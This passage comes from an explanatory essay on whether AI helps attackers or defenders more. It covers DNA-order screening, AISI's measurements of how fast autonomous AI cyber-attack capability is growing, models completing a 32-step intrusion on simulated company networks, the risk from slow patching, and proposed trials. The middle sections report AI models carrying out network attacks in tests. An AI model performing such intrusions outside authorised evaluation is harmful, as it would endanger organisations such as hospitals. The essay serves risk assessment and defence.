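Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests to try to prevent an attack altogether. Bostrom would prefer a small number of closely monitored providers to a world where anyone can buy a DNA synthesis machine. AI could help with the screening, but even if nine companies in ten check their orders, an attacker can look for the tenth. The trial didn't measure how much difficulty screening adds, because participants chose their materials from a stocked inventory.

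### AI that attacks networks

In cybersecurity, researchers can test AI systems on the whole task because nobody has to handle a dangerous substance. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is roughly a sixfold increase per year. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or just under a threefold increase per year.

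Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because both models succeeded on nearly all of its longest tasks. Only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

AISI also built two simulated company networks and gave models a foothold inside them. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack on one of them. A later version completed that attack in six of ten attempts and the attack on the other network in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

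The networks were small and nobody was defending them, so these results show what AI can do once it is inside a poorly protected organisation. AISI notes that they don't show whether AI could get into a well-protected one, and it is adding active defences to its tests.

There is less evidence that AI helps defenders. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, but it gives no figures for how many flaws they found or repaired. The number repaired matters more, because a flaw that defenders have found is still dangerous until they fix it.

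Publishing a software patch can help attackers, since it shows them the flaw being fixed. Suppose a hospital takes 20 days to install a patch, and attackers used to need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, so the hospital was safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the hospital is exposed for 15 days, even if AI also helped the software company find the flaw. AI could therefore protect large technology companies while making organisations that install patches slowly less safe.

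### Software can change faster than bodies

A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days and send the fix to every customer. Nobody can update the human immune system this way, because a vaccine has to go through trials, be manufactured, and be given to each person, often more than once.

| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers exploit | Flaws in software, which companies can rewrite | Weaknesses of the human body, which stay much the same |
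| Looking for weaknesses in advance | Defenders can safely attack a copy of their own system | Some experiments could themselves start an outbreak |
| Time needed for a repair | Sometimes days, but some organisations install it late or never | About eleven months for the first COVID-19 vaccines |
| What one success can do | Usually damages particular organisations, but widely used software can spread the harm | Can start an outbreak that spreads from person to person |

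Giving defenders new AI models first is more promising for software than for biology. Software defenders can search their own code and repair it before attackers get the same model. In biology, a few months' lead may not be enough to prepare for a disease nobody has seen yet. It would still help with cleaner indoor air, better masks and faster detection. These may be the best candidates for differential technology development in biology, because they don't require anyone to predict which disease an attacker will choose.

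*Superintelligence Strategy* similarly recommends widely spreading technologies that mainly help defenders, but not catastrophic ones that mainly help attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking how to push the balance towards defence is probably more useful than deciding which side it favours.

Cyberattacks also seem less likely than pathogens to cause extinction on their own. They could contribute to it, for instance by disabling hospitals during a pandemic or by letting thieves steal a dangerous AI system. A sufficiently lethal and contagious pathogen could kill people everywhere even if nothing else went wrong. AI could therefore increase the total risk to human survival even if it greatly improved computer security and increased biological risk only slightly.

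### What would settle the question

Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with current models and more people. They would need about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. A separate trial with trained biologists, using harmless tasks, would show whether AI helps experts more than beginners. Researchers would have to keep repeating these trials, because AISI found that even a later version of the same model could perform noticeably better.

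Some results might be too dangerous to publish in full. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed that risk for Hong and colleagues before authorising publication. Governments could use a similar board and share the details only with people who need them.

Useful measures of defences against disease are how long they take and how often they fail. Health authorities could run drills to see how long it takes to notice a simulated outbreak and to begin producing a vaccine. Authorised testers could send DNA companies harmless orders that look suspicious and count how many companies accept them. If AI shortened the response times and led companies to refuse more of these orders, while a larger trial found that it gave little help to beginners or experts, that would be good evidence that AI was helping defenders more than attackers.

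Researchers could compare how long attackers take to exploit a newly published software flaw with how long organisations take to repair it. They would need separate figures for hospitals, water companies and other slow adopters, since an average dominated by large technology companies could improve even as slow adopters fell further behind. AISI's tests on defended networks would also help, particularly if the defenders had the same model as the attackers and the researchers varied how much computing power each side could use. Garfinkel and Dafoe's work suggests that more computing power should help the attackers at first. Such tests could show how much is needed before the advantage passes to the defenders, and whether an ordinary hospital could afford that much.
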